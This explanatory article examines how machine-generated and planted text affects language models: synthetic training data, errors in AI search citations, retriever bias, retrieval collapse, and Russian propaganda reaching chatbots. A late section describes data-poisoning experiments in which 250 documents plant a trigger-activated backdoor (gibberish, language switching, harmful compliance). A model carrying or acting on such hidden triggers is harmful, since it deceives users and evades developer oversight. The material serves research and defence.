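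Checking answers is another way to bring in outside information. If a model solves a math problem correctly 60% of the time, training on all its answers teaches many mistakes, but a reliable checker can remove the wrong answers first. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) describes a process that generates many candidate instructions, selects some, and has a strong model label them with verified answers. Each new model starts from the same base model and trains on all the verified examples collected so far, which combines checking with accumulation.

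Checking can still change what a corpus contains. Suppose half of the problems are easy and half are hard, and the model solves 90% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones. If it tries each problem once, a perfect checker leaves a set in which every answer is right but only a quarter of the problems are hard. A developer can correct this by asking for more attempts at hard problems. Much of what people write, including opinions, dialects and accounts of personal experience, has no checker, so deciding what to keep raises the same difficulties as filtering web pages.

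### Newer models keep improving

OpenAI's results suggest that generated text isn't yet ruining pretraining. If it were, newer base models should predict text worse, or at least improve more slowly. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's record of its models' log-perplexity, which is the average training penalty from the nurse example applied to text the models haven't trained on. Lower log-perplexity means better prediction. Pachocki wants developers to use the measure to compare models and set shared safety standards.

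The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own program code. Aubard (2026), in *OpenAI dévoile ses chiffres internes*, gives approximate values of 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for an unnamed model. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated that the value fell about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and 0.156 a year after February 2026, about seven times as fast. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the figures as evidence that pretraining progress has not stalled.

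Given these figures, a general decline in OpenAI's base models is very unlikely, even though machine-generated text has spread quickly across the web since 2023. The figures don't show that this text is harmless, because OpenAI may have filtered much of it out, and better training methods or more computing power could outweigh any damage from the rest. Measuring that damage would require training a second model in the same way on a corpus without machine-generated web pages, and OpenAI's record contains no such comparison.

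The figures are also limited because the test material is program code. Code follows strict rules, so a model could get better at predicting it while losing rare facts, minority dialects or unusual opinions, which early collapse removes first. If models wrote some of the code in the sample, newer models might predict it better partly because they trained on similar machine-written code.

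## What goes wrong when a model looks things up on the web?

Machine-generated pages that an assistant finds in a web search can affect its answer even if the model was never trained on them. The answer then depends on which pages the search returns and how the model interprets them.

### From question to cited answer

In May 2024 Google began showing AI Overviews, summaries written by a language model, above the search results of everyone in the United States. Within days, one advised a user whose cheese kept sliding off the pizza to mix about an eighth of a cup of non-toxic glue into the sauce. People traced the advice to a joke a Reddit user had posted 11 years earlier.

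Systems that search the web usually answer a question in five steps, and errors and biases can enter at each step. The system first rewrites the question as one or more search queries, so "Why does the cheese slide off my pizza?" might become "cheese not sticking to pizza fix". A false assumption in the question can carry over into the query. *Answer Bubbles* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) cites research which found that rewording a question without changing its meaning can affect whether a system searches and how good its answer is.

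The system then searches an index for candidate pages. It can't find pages that its crawler isn't allowed to visit, and reputable news sites block AI crawlers more often than misinformation sites do. On some subjects, little reliable text exists. A ranking program then orders the candidates, mainly by how well they match the question, and passes only the top few to the model. The Reddit joke matched very well because it was about cheese and pizza and offered a fix.

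In the fourth step, the model reads the selected pages and writes an answer. It can misread a page, combine two pages wrongly or miss a joke, which is probably what happened with the glue. Finally, the system cites its sources, but a link doesn't guarantee that the page supports the sentence next to it. Few people check, and Huang and colleagues quote Pew Research Center figures showing that people clicked on a cited source in only 1% of visits to pages with an AI Overview.

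### Checking 98,020 claims

More than 2 billion people now see Google's AI Overviews. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) entered 55,393 trending searches from a US location between 13 March and 21 April 2026. An overview appeared for 64.7% of searches phrased as questions and 9.5% of the others. The researchers collected 7,583 overviews and had a language model split them into separate claims and compare each claim with the text of the cited pages.

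| What the cited pages do | Share of claims |
|---|---|
| State the claim directly | 84.6% |
| Support it in broader or vaguer terms | 4.4% |
| Contradict one another about it | 1.4% |
| Contradict it | 2.7% |
| Don't mention it | 7.0% |

The last three rows make up 11.0% of the claims. The average overview had 13 claims, so between one and two of them lacked support. Two people also labelled 100 of the claims and agreed with the model on 98.

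The 7.0% is probably too high, because Xu and colleagues didn't collect text from social media or video sites. YouTube, Facebook and Instagram alone supplied nearly 13% of the citations, and a claim that came only from a YouTube video would count as unsupported. The audit also tested whether overviews matched their sources, not whether they were true, so an overview that accurately repeated the glue joke would have passed. More than half of the searches were about sport, so the error rate for medical or legal questions could be quite different.

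Xu and colleagues also compared the credibility of the cited sites with that of sites on the first page of ordinary search results, using ratings of news sites from 0 to 1. The cited sites averaged 0.73 and the first-page sites 0.61. Nearly 30% of the cited sites did not appear on the first page. Claims that cited more credible sites were not much more faithful to their sources, so choosing better sites would not by itself fix the unsupported claims.

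*Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and Reilly, 2026) found that overviews appeared for 96.4% of its medical questions but cited only 44.4% of the top five ordinary results. The overviews favoured commercial publishers such as WebMD and Healthline over academic and government sources such as the Cleveland Clinic and Britain's National Health Service. The pages they cited scored lower than the ordinary results on four of six credibility criteria.

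The two studies measured different things. The study by Agnoli and colleagues is the better guide for medical questions, because Xu and colleagues had only 74 health overviews and used ratings that apply to whole sites and were designed for news.

### Which sites do AI answers cite?

In the audit by Xu and colleagues, the most cited sites were YouTube (5.5% of citations), Wikipedia (4.4%), Facebook (3.7%), Instagram (3.7%) and USA Today (2.8%). The 100 most cited sites received 57% of the citations. The rest went to more than 7,000 sites, and 56% of all cited sites appeared only once in 40 days.

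Systems differ in the kinds of sites they cite. Huang and colleagues gave several systems 11,000 questions that people had typed into Google. GPT-4o mini, with access to web search, took 27.3% of its citations from encyclopedias and reference sites and 0.1% from social media and forums. AI Overviews took about 10% from the first group and 8.5% from the second. The two systems shared only 24% of their 100 most cited sites.

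Even for a single product, citation figures depend on how researchers collect them. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, asked four assistants 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. ChatGPT cited 14.7 sources per answer and Gemini 7.3. *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) used different questions and counted 396,188 citations. In that study, ChatGPT cited 2.0 pages per answer and Gemini 10.1, while Perplexity cited nothing in 96% of its answers. Brands' own websites made up 64% of ChatGPT's citations there, and Reddit made up 13% of Gemini's.

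Outsiders can't easily tell how ChatGPT chooses its sources. *Measuring AI Search Visibility for AEO and GEO* (2026) compared the pages ChatGPT cited with the search results its interface exposed. Only 5 of the 604 cited pages were among the 1,481 exposed results.

Many of the published figures come from companies that help brands appear in AI answers. One of them, Promptwatch, found that Reddit's share of ChatGPT's search citations averaged 3.83% from 18 July to 7 August 2026, then dropped below 1% by 14 August and averaged 0.52% over the next few days. Axios' *Reddit fades from ChatGPT citations* reports that Promptwatch thought the obvious explanation was a change in how ChatGPT selects sources, but couldn't rule out a fault in its own data. Over the same period, Reddit citations fell by 11% in Google's AI Overviews and by 31% in AI Mode, its chatbot-style search.

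A similar report in autumn 2025 had already been disputed. Promptwatch's data showed a steep drop in ChatGPT's citations of Reddit, and Reddit's share price fell. But its rival Profound found only a modest decline, from 1.8% in June to 1.2% that autumn, according to Axios' *Brands turn to Reddit as AI makes it impossible to ignore*. Both companies benefit when customers think citations need constant watching, and neither company's figures can be checked against OpenAI's records.

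A site's share of citations doesn't show how much it influenced the answers. Huang and colleagues measured how far each cited page supported the statements in a summary. In AI Overviews, support from forums and social media was 22 percentage points below the average for the sources cited alongside them, while Wikipedia's was 5 points above. Citation share therefore overstates the influence of sites like Reddit on these summaries. Short pages had much less influence than long ones when the researchers scored each page by its best-matching passage, but the difference almost disappeared when they averaged over all the passages on a page.

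GPT-4o mini also used 40% fewer tentative words, such as "perhaps", when it could search. AI Overviews used 60% fewer than GPT-4o mini without search, but they come from a different model with a much terser style, so search may not be the reason.

### Do search programs prefer machine-generated text?

Allaham and Diakopoulos were able to collect the text of 19,154 cited pages, and an AI-text detector classed about 16% of them as machine-generated. The share ranged from 7.3% for ChatGPT to 27.8% for Microsoft's Copilot. These are probably underestimates, because the detector wrongly flagged none of 200 human-written texts but missed 31% of 105 articles from sites that journalists had identified as machine-written.

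The 16% share is lower than the share for the web as a whole, where Visokay and colleagues estimated that models had written or revised about a third of English pages. But this is weak evidence about whether assistants favour machine-generated pages, because an assistant chooses only among pages on the right subject. A study by Kakimov and colleagues, which *User First Intelligence* (2026) summarises, compared pages at similar positions in the search results for questions about matters such as health and money. It found that AI Overviews cited the machine-generated pages more often.

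Laboratory experiments can test for a preference more directly. For *Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2023) had Meta's Llama 2 rewrite 5,183 scientific abstracts without changing their meaning. They mixed the rewrites with the originals and searched for abstracts relevant to 300 scientific claims. Human judges rated the original and the rewrite equally relevant in all 50 pairs they checked, so a neutral search program should rank each kind first about equally often.

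| Program | How it works | Relevant original first | Relevant rewrite first |
|---|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF | Keywords | 22.0% | 17.0% |
| BM25 | Keywords | 26.7% | 21.0% |
| ANCE | Neural search | 15.3% | 24.7% |
| TAS-B | Neural search | 20.0% | 31.7% |
| Contriever | Neural search | 24.0% | 31.0% |
| monoT5 | Neural re-ranking | 19.7% | 39.7% |

Keyword programs count the words that a query and a passage share, giving rare words more weight. They favoured the human originals. When ChatGPT wrote the rewrites instead, the keyword program TF-IDF still favoured the originals, but another, BM25, ranked originals and rewrites first equally often. Neural search programs turn the query and each passage into a list of numbers and score how closely the lists match. They favoured the rewrites, as did monoT5, a neural program that reorders the results of a keyword search.

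Dai and colleagues suggested that models write more focused text, with fewer side topics, which makes it easier to match. They also found that the rewrites had lower perplexity, meaning they are more predictable to a language model. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025) developed this finding into a causal explanation in *Perplexity Trap*. They had Llama 2 rewrite the same passages at different temperatures and found that ANCE, a retrieval model, gave the more predictable versions higher scores.

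They then estimated the effect of predictability with a statistical method that compares human and machine text. Lower perplexity significantly raised the score in 10 of 18 combinations of search program and text collection. But the method assumes that machine authorship affects the score only through perplexity. If rewriting also makes a passage more focused, as Dai and colleagues found, the estimate includes that effect.

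Later experiments suggest that the bias towards machine text comes from the examples on which developers train search programs. Developers train many of them on MS MARCO, a Microsoft collection of search questions with passages that people have marked as relevant. Xion and Nejdl (2026) repeated the test in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, using a version of Contriever that had not yet been trained on these examples. It ranked a human original first for 27.7% of the claims and a rewrite first for 22.7%, the reverse of the result in the table. Other programs without this training favoured human text in one collection and machine text in another. Xion and Nejdl also measured perplexity with the search programs' own internal representations, and it predicted relevance barely better than chance.

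Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, confirmed the pattern with 13 search programs and 14 text collections. The five programs trained mainly on marked passages favoured machine text in every collection, though some differences were too small to be significant. Results for the other eight were mixed, but when the researchers trained three of them on MS MARCO, all three shifted towards machine text.

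This might happen because a program that learns to recognise the style of passages people marked as relevant will also give higher scores to text from a language model. The marked passages are more predictable than the rest of MS MARCO and use slightly more specific words, and machine rewrites differ from human originals in the same two ways. Predictability can be only a small part of the marked passages' style, because its correlation with the programs' scores was between −0.02 and −0.03.

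These experiments used open programs and rewrites of existing passages. Commercial search engines also use signals such as links, and a new machine-generated page has few of those, so the preference could be weaker in practice.

### Filling the search results with machine-generated pages

*Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web* (Yu, Kim and Kim, 2026) simulates how search results change as machine-generated pages multiply. The researchers, who work for the South Korean search company Naver, took 1,000 questions with known answers from MS MARCO and collected ten pages for each through Google. In each of 20 rounds, they added one machine-generated page per question, until these pages made up two thirds of the pool. A ranking program selected the top ten pages, and GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, used them to answer the question.

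They ran the simulation with two kinds of added page. For the polished pages, GPT-5 nano played the role of a search marketing specialist and combined several original pages into one article with distinctive keywords. For the misleading pages, a model wrote a clickbait article without seeing the originals, then replaced names and facts with plausible false ones. The table shows the results after 20 rounds. At that point, a ranking program with no preference would have filled about 67% of the top ten with added pages.

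| Added pages | Ranking program | Share of top ten | Share of cited pages | Correct answers at start | Correct answers at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polished | BM25 (keywords) | 81% | 87% | 68.2% | 67.7% |
| Polished | GPT-5 nano | 80% | 82% | 68.4% | 70.2% |
| Misleading | BM25 (keywords) | 19% | 0.5% | 68.2% | 65.6% |
| Misleading | GPT-5 nano | 0.1% | 0% | 68.4% | 67.9% |

The polished pages took over most of the results, while the answers stayed about as accurate as before. When these pages made up half of the pool, they already filled 68% of the top ten with BM25 and 76% with GPT-5 nano. The misleading pages did far less well. BM25 ranked some of them in the top ten, but the answering model rarely cited them. Accuracy dropped, but by an amount small enough to be chance.

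Yu and colleagues see the first result as a warning that accuracy can look fine while the variety of sources collapses. But by the researchers' own check, 67% of the polished pages contained the correct answer, compared with 52% of the original pages, so a good ranking program should have ranked them higher regardless of who wrote them. GPT-5 nano also wrote the pages it later ranked and may have favoured its own style, although that can't explain the similar result with BM25.

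The study also measured the share of machine-generated pages, not how much the pages differed, so its figures don't show how much variety was lost. Some loss is plausible because every polished page recombined the same ten originals. Those originals came from Google's current results and may themselves have included machine-generated text.

### When a model retrieves its own answers

In *RAG Collapse*, Druck and Smith (2026) measured how varied a model's answers were over successive rounds of retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which means answering with retrieved text. They collected the pages that ChatGPT or Google's AI Overviews had cited for 1,019 questions. Most asked for the best of something, such as restaurants or video games, and the rest were open questions, such as how to improve a personal brand. A model answered from these pages, then expanded some of its answers into online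 articles, which became sources for the next round. In every round, Druck and Smith asked the same question ten times and compared the answers.

The simulations introduced the articles in three ways. Replace All ran for up to 10 rounds and replaced every source at once with articles based on the previous round's answers. Replace One ran for up to 20 rounds and swapped one original page for an article in each round, so original pages and articles competed for some time. Search, the most realistic version, ran for up to 30 rounds. It kept all the original pages in a pool, added one article each round, and used a search program to select the ten most relevant passages.

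A simulation counted as collapsed if all ten answers named the same items or, for open questions, if GPT-5.2 judged every pair of answers it compared to be essentially the same. The counts below are totals across the separate experiments.

| Version | Simulations | Collapsed at the start | Collapsed at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace All | 158 | 20 (13%) | 141 (89%) |
| Replace One | 368 | 26 (7%) | 321 (87%) |
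| Search | 1,002 | 80 (8%) | 754 (75%) |
| Total | 1,528 | 126 (8%) | 1,216 (79.6%) |

The headline figure of 79.6% therefore includes some questions that produced uniform answers from the start. In a control without any of the model's own articles, answers varied from round to round but did not collapse, so repeated questioning alone can't explain the collapse. Most of the simulations used versions of GPT-5.2. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro were tested only with Replace One, and their answers also collapsed in most cases, though somewhat less often for Gemini.

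One question asked for the best streamers on Twitch, a live video site. At first, some names appeared in all ten answers and others in only two. After five rounds of Replace One, every name appeared in either all of the answers or none. Ninja, whom the model had often mentioned at the start, had disappeared, while xQc had risen from half of the answers to all of them. When Druck and Smith repeated the simulation, different names survived. Chance therefore helps determine which names survive, as it does with the die in model collapse. But it has more effect on an answer based on about ten sources than on a corpus of billions of pages.

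Collapse also began surprisingly early. In Replace One, about 3% of the "best of" questions had uniform answers at the start. That share rose to 23% after the model's own article replaced one source, and only to 29% after its articles had replaced all of them.

The model relied heavily on that single article. It cited 39% of its own articles, compared with 9% of the original pages that a detector classed as machine-generated and 7% of those classed as human-written. Part of the difference arose because its articles answered the question more directly and were better organised. But among pages that GPT-5.2 gave top marks for directness, organisation and relevance, the model still cited 38% of its own articles and 13% of the others.

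Druck and Smith suggest that models prefer their own work. The cause could be style, or it could be content, since an article based on a model's answer contains exactly what the model would tend to generate again. Testing the model with articles by a different model would help separate these explanations, but the researchers have not yet done this. The model cited the other machine-generated pages only slightly more often than human ones, so the result is weak evidence about machine-generated text in general.

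Druck and Smith used a detector that classed 38.9% of the pages ChatGPT had cited in January 2026 as machine-generated, far more than the 7.3% that Allaham and Diakopoulos found. Much of the gap is probably due to the different questions in the two studies, because Druck and Smith's share was 41% for "best of" questions, which marketers target, and 21% for open ones. They also used a different detector and counted pages that mixed human and machine text as machine-generated.

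Both researchers work for Graphite, the marketing agency behind the estimate that half of new articles are machine-generated. Some of the questions came from Graphite's tool for tracking AI systems' responses to particular prompts. The company therefore has a commercial interest in the idea that a single article can change what AI systems recommend. It has published the raw data, so others can check the analysis.

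The simulations' most important omission is new writing by people. If a question starts with ten pages and the model adds 30 articles, the model's articles make up 75% of the pool. If people also publish 30 new pages in the same period, that share falls to 43%. Druck and Smith left out new human pages because they would have had to guess how many to add and what they would contain. Such pages would probably slow the collapse, though the strong effect of a single article suggests that they might not prevent it.

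The simulations also assume that somebody repeatedly publishes the model's answer to the same question, and that search engines don't remove near-copies. Druck and Smith don't claim that such a collapse is already happening. But AI answers may discourage some of the human writing that could counteract it. Xu and colleagues cite a randomised experiment in which AI Overviews reduced clicks on ordinary search results by 38%. They also cite a study that attributes a 15% fall in visits to English Wikipedia articles to AI Overviews.

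## Can people plant text to change what models say?

People can change an AI assistant's answers by publishing pages for the assistant to find when it searches the web, mainly on subjects that few others have written about. Changing what a model learns in training looks harder, and nobody has publicly shown that a propaganda campaign has deliberately done so with a commercial model. Audits of chatbots seldom distinguish between the two methods. They also tend to group text published to reach models with text that was written to persuade people and reached models by accident.

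### Text for people and text for models

On 20 October 2026, two weeks before the American midterm elections, a video falsely accused James Talarico, a Senate candidate in Texas, of misconduct. More than 850,000 people viewed it in a day. By the next morning, Google's AI Overviews and Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot were repeating the accusation, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. Researchers traced the video to Storm-1516, a Russia-linked group known for fake whistleblowers. The video was aimed at voters, and it isn't clear that the group was also trying to reach chatbots. The chatbots probably repeated the claim because no reliable outlet had rebutted it yet. Models have also accidentally absorbed scripted Chinese news through training.

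The Pravda network consists of about 150 websites that republish, in dozens of languages, material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers. The AI Incident Database's *Report 4853* (2025), which reproduces an investigation by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, gives an estimate of 3.6 million articles in 2024. Yet one of the network's English sites had only 955 visitors a month. The American Sunlight Project, a nonprofit, concluded that the network was probably trying to influence AI models, and called the tactic "LLM grooming".

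The tiny audience is good evidence that the sites aren't meant for human readers, but it doesn't prove their purpose. The network started in April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT came out, so chatbots can hardly have been its original target. Its operators may also want to impress whoever pays them. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, point out that Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets.

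Text aimed at models may not influence them much more than text aimed at people does. *AI and Data Voids* (Sadeghi, 2025) reports that ten leading chatbots repeated Storm-1516's stories in 31.75% of their answers in July 2024. In NewsGuard's audit of the Pravda network's claims the following March, the figure was 33.55%. The comparison is only suggestive, because the audits used different claims and the Pravda network also spreads some of Storm-1516's stories.

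### Why one audit found 33% and another 5%

Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) made the March 2025 figure widely known in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*. Seven months later, Alyukov and colleagues reported that chatbots supported Kremlin-linked falsehoods in only 5% of answers. That same month, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group that studies extremism and disinformation, published a third audit, *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025).

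| | Sadeghi and Blachez | Alyukov and colleagues | Maristany de las Casas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| Questions | 15 false claims, each in neutral, leading and malign wording | 13 yes-or-no questions, each asked eight times | 15 questions about the war in Ukraine, in five languages |
| Answers | 450 | 416 | 300 |
| What the main figure counts | Repeats the false claim, even with a caveat | Confirms the false claim | Cites a source tied to the Russian state |
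| Main figure | 33.55% | 5% | 18% |
| Answers linking to the Pravda network | 56 (12%) | 34 (8%) | 2 at most (under 1%) |

The first two audits differ much less in how often chatbots linked to the network (12% and 8%) than in their main figures. Most of the gap in the main figures must therefore come from how the chatbots handled the claims and how the researchers scored the answers.

Prompt wording is one likely cause. A third of NewsGuard's prompts tried to make the chatbot produce misinformation, and another third assumed that the false claim was true. When NewsGuard asked why Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had banned Donald Trump's app Truth Social, six of the ten chatbots repeated the story as fact, although the app was never available in Ukraine. Alyukov and colleagues instead asked whether Zelensky had banned it and requested a yes or no, an explanation and sources, and none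 of the answers linked to the Pravda network. Maristany de las Casas compared wordings directly and found that chatbots cited Russian state-linked sources in 11% of answers to neutral questions, 18% to biased ones and 24% to malicious ones.

NewsGuard also used a broader definition of misinformation. It counted answers that repeated a claim with only a caveat urging caution, while Alyukov and colleagues counted only answers that confirmed the claim. They say NewsGuard also counted answers that flagged a claim as disinformation, but NewsGuard's published rules class those as debunks. Their complaint about transparency is stronger. NewsGuard didn't release its full set of prompts or separate results for each wording, so nobody else can recalculate its figure without the malign prompts. NewsGuard also has a commercial interest in the problem, because it launched a service alongside the audit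 to protect models from foreign influence operations.

Timing may have lowered the second figure. Alyukov and colleagues asked their 13 questions on 22 April 2025, almost seven weeks after NewsGuard's report, and took five of them from that report. By then a chatbot that searched the web could find NewsGuard's corrections, and companies had had time to block the sites. When NewsGuard repeated its audit in May, some chatbots had stopped citing the network but still repeated Russian falsehoods, citing other propaganda sites instead.

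The 5% and 8% also rest on less evidence than 416 independent answers would provide, because each chatbot usually answered the same question the same way. All 34 links to the network came from five of the 52 question-chatbot pairs, four of which involved Copilot. A slightly different choice of questions could have changed the result a lot. Gemini gave 14 of the 21 answers that supported a falsehood, but it never linked to the network. Those errors had other causes, unless Gemini used the network's pages without citing them or had learned the claims in training.

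Maristany de las Casas found almost no links to the Pravda network, probably because the questions covered broad topics such as peace talks and refugees instead of particular stories the network had published. The 18% in that audit measures exposure to state-linked sources, and an answer can cite such a source while rejecting its claims.

More recent results fall between the two earlier ones. In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard asked six chatbots neutral and leading questions about 15 new falsehoods from Russia, China and Iran. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that the chatbots debunked the falsehoods about three quarters of the time. Ordinary search results failed to challenge falsehoods more often than the chatbots did, and the AI summaries above those results failed more often still. Bing's summaries failed to debunk most of the falsehoods they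 were tested on. Chatbots debunked 48% of the claims in NewsGuard's 2025 test, but part of the improvement since then comes from dropping the malign prompts.

The think tank Demos tested five companies' models on 50 claims from a fake human rights organisation that the European Union has sanctioned. *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) reports that 16.6% of answers endorsed the claims or treated them as a legitimate part of the debate, while 52% rejected them in some way. The models included small ones that developers use but the public rarely sees. OpenAI replied that its model in the test had never been the one behind ChatGPT and had since been retired.

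### Data voids

A data void is a subject on which little reliable text exists, so poor sources dominate search results. Suppose a search picks ten relevant pages at random and passes them to the model. If five of 500 relevant pages are planted, the model will receive 0.1 planted pages on average. If only ten relevant pages exist and five are planted, it will receive all five.

Alyukov and colleagues argue that data voids explain their results better than grooming. They asked three questions about famous claims, such as whether NATO forces are fighting in Ukraine, and none of the 96 answers linked to the Pravda network. Answers to five questions about obscure details found only in the network's stories contained 20 of the 34 links to it. The other 14 were in answers to NewsGuard's questions, which were also very specific.

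This pattern shows where planted pages succeed, but it is weak evidence about motive, since a campaign that filled data voids on purpose would produce the same pattern. Alyukov and colleagues accept that they can't rule this out, though they argue that the network doesn't seem to target voids, because it copies pro-Kremlin material whether or not other media cover the subject. But a publisher that puts out millions of articles will fill some voids without choosing them, and may still hope that chatbots read them, so the data-void and grooming explanations can both be true.

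Anyone who invents an event also creates a data void, because no reporter has written about something that didn't happen. In January 2025, Russian state media claimed that a Danish pilot named Jepp Hansen had died in a missile strike while training Ukrainian forces. Denmark's military denied having such an instructor, but several chatbots repeated the story. *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (2026) found that a single page was sometimes enough to sway a model's answer on such a subject.

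*Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), from the Global Disinformation Index (GDI), measured how often models repeat contested or false Kremlin claims when asked about known data voids, which are topics that lack mainstream coverage. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated the claims in 70% of 128 answers and Mistral Large in 71%, including answers that also cast doubt on them. Claude presented the claim as true in 28% of the answers that repeated it (about 20% of all its answers), and Mistral did so in 48% (about 34%). Mistral was also inconsistent. When GDI asked it eight times whether Russia had taken a particular Ukrainian village, its answers varied between finding no evidence, reporting the claim with a warning, reporting it without one and stating it as fact. Ordinary users will see such errors far less often, because GDI asked only about data voids.

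A much larger audit suggests that data voids can't be the whole explanation. *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026) analysed 18,263 answers that four AI assistants gave about Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election and counted citations of sources that hostile states own or influence.

| Language of the question | Answers citing such a source |
|---|---|
| Russian | 34.6% |
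| English | 9.8% |
| Latvian | 4.0% |

Latvian had the lowest rate even though far less text exists in Latvian than in Russian or English, so a shortage of text in a language doesn't by itself lead assistants to propaganda. The sources also appeared most often on well-documented topics. More likely, assistants favour pages in the language of the question, and the Russian state controls or influences many of the pages in Russian. The Pravda network accounted for only 1% of the citations in question, and openly state-run media and institutions dominated. The rate didn't rise before the election, which Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues take as a sign that the assistants' ordinary search methods mattered more than a coordinated campaign. The answers were generally factual, but they rarely told readers about a source's links to a state.

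### From the web archive to the model

The audits above mostly test what assistants find when they search. To learn whether the Pravda network could also affect training, the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab looked for the network's pages in Common Crawl. The lab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (April 2026) reports that the archive held 37 of the network's English pages in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later.

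That is still a very small share. Even if all 40,000 pages were in a single monthly crawl, which covers about 2 billion pages, they would make up one page in 50,000. By comparison, state-coordinated text made up about one in 60 of the Chinese documents that Waight and colleagues searched. The network's share would be larger among pages about the war in Ukraine, and perhaps in languages with less text, but DFRLab counted only English pages.

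The pages also have to get past developers' filters, and some developers remove these sites by name. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes this filtering for a multilingual European model. The network's claims could still reach training data indirectly. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found that Wikipedia editors had used the network's sites as sources, and a filter that blocks those sites won't remove a Wikipedia article that repeats their claims.

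DFRLab couldn't determine whether any model had learned from the network's articles. Like Waight and colleagues, it tested for memorised text by giving a model the opening of an article. But the training data for that model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, ends in December 2023, before the network published most of its material.

Older propaganda gave mixed results. During 2023, Common Crawl archived nearly 10,000 pages from a website run by Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, but the researchers couldn't get the model to reproduce any of them. The model did reproduce, almost word for word, an article by the Russian state broadcaster RT about American laboratories in Ukraine. The archive held at least 17 copies of that article, and a model is more likely to memorise text that is repeated in its training data. Meta may also have filtered the Doppelgänger site out of the training data.

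A model can pick up a claim from many articles without being able to recite any of them, so memorised wording is not the same as influence. DFRLab's prediction that the archived pages will "almost certainly skew" future answers therefore goes beyond its evidence.

### What 250 documents can do

DFRLab and others have cited an experiment by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute as proof that a few hundred pages can corrupt a large model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights from scratch and mixed 100, 250 or 500 harmful documents into the training text. The documents taught the models only one behaviour, which was to produce gibberish when a particular trigger phrase appeared in the prompt. Otherwise the models wrote normally.

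The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest. For the largest models, the harmful documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. This result suggests that larger models are no safer, at least for this behaviour. Researchers had assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of a corpus, which would make larger models harder to attack.

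The 250 pages that can teach a model to respond to a trigger phrase may not be enough to change its opinions. Almost no other text shows what should come after the trigger, so the model learns this almost entirely from the planted documents. But planted text about NATO is mixed with everything else in the corpus about NATO. If 100,000 documents discuss a policy, another 250 are only about 0.25% of the total, and a model that reproduces the proportions in its training text will barely change. The trigger attack also has no effect on users who never type the trigger.

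Souly and colleagues also tested two other behaviours: switching from English to German, and complying with harmful requests, which they added during post-training. Both again depended on a trigger. They didn't test whether a behaviour planted in pretraining survives the post-training that commercial models go through. In the language-switching experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. Their largest model was also small by current standards, and Olmo 3 trained on more than 20 times as much text.

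Training on enough false text can change a model's factual answers without any trigger. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained eight models on false documents and compared them with models trained on matching true ones. At what they call a dose of 1,000, the models gave the planted answer to a direct question 95.8% to 100% of the time. But when the models had to use the same fact in a card game, they made the choice that fit the falsehood only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than the models trained on true documents. An audit that uses only direct questions could therefore overstate how much a falsehood affects a model's behaviour.

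In a second test, Tian and Rizoiu used misleading Facebook posts about arson arrests during Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. Some models did not retain the posts' inflated number of arrests but still produced claims that police had arrested people for arson. Misleading wording had this effect even when the number in the training posts stayed at 24, so correcting the figures in a text may not correct what a model learns from it.

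These results and the experiment that trained Llama models on scripted Chinese news are more relevant than the gibberish experiment to whether planted text can change a model's opinions. But nobody knows how many pages it would take to have the same effect if a developer mixed them with trillions of tokens from the start and then applied full post-training.

### Companies and pranksters on forums

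Businesses also want to influence AI answers, because customers ask chatbots what to buy. An industry called generative engine optimisation now sells this influence, much as search engine optimisation sells higher positions in search results. Hannah Perry of Demos told Nilsson-Julien that the industry's methods include creating content specifically for language models and using Reddit, Quora and Wikipedia to alter what is already online.

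Much of this is ordinary publicity, such as a manufacturer putting accurate specifications on its own website. It is more troubling when a company's employee or contractor poses as a customer on a forum, because a model has little information to distinguish that post from a real customer's. Answers about products may also be easier to influence than answers about politics, since a niche product can have very few independent reviews. Carl Miller, co-founder of Demos's social media research unit, says the study doesn't accuse these companies of working for governments, but he worries that governments could easily adopt the techniques the industry is developing.

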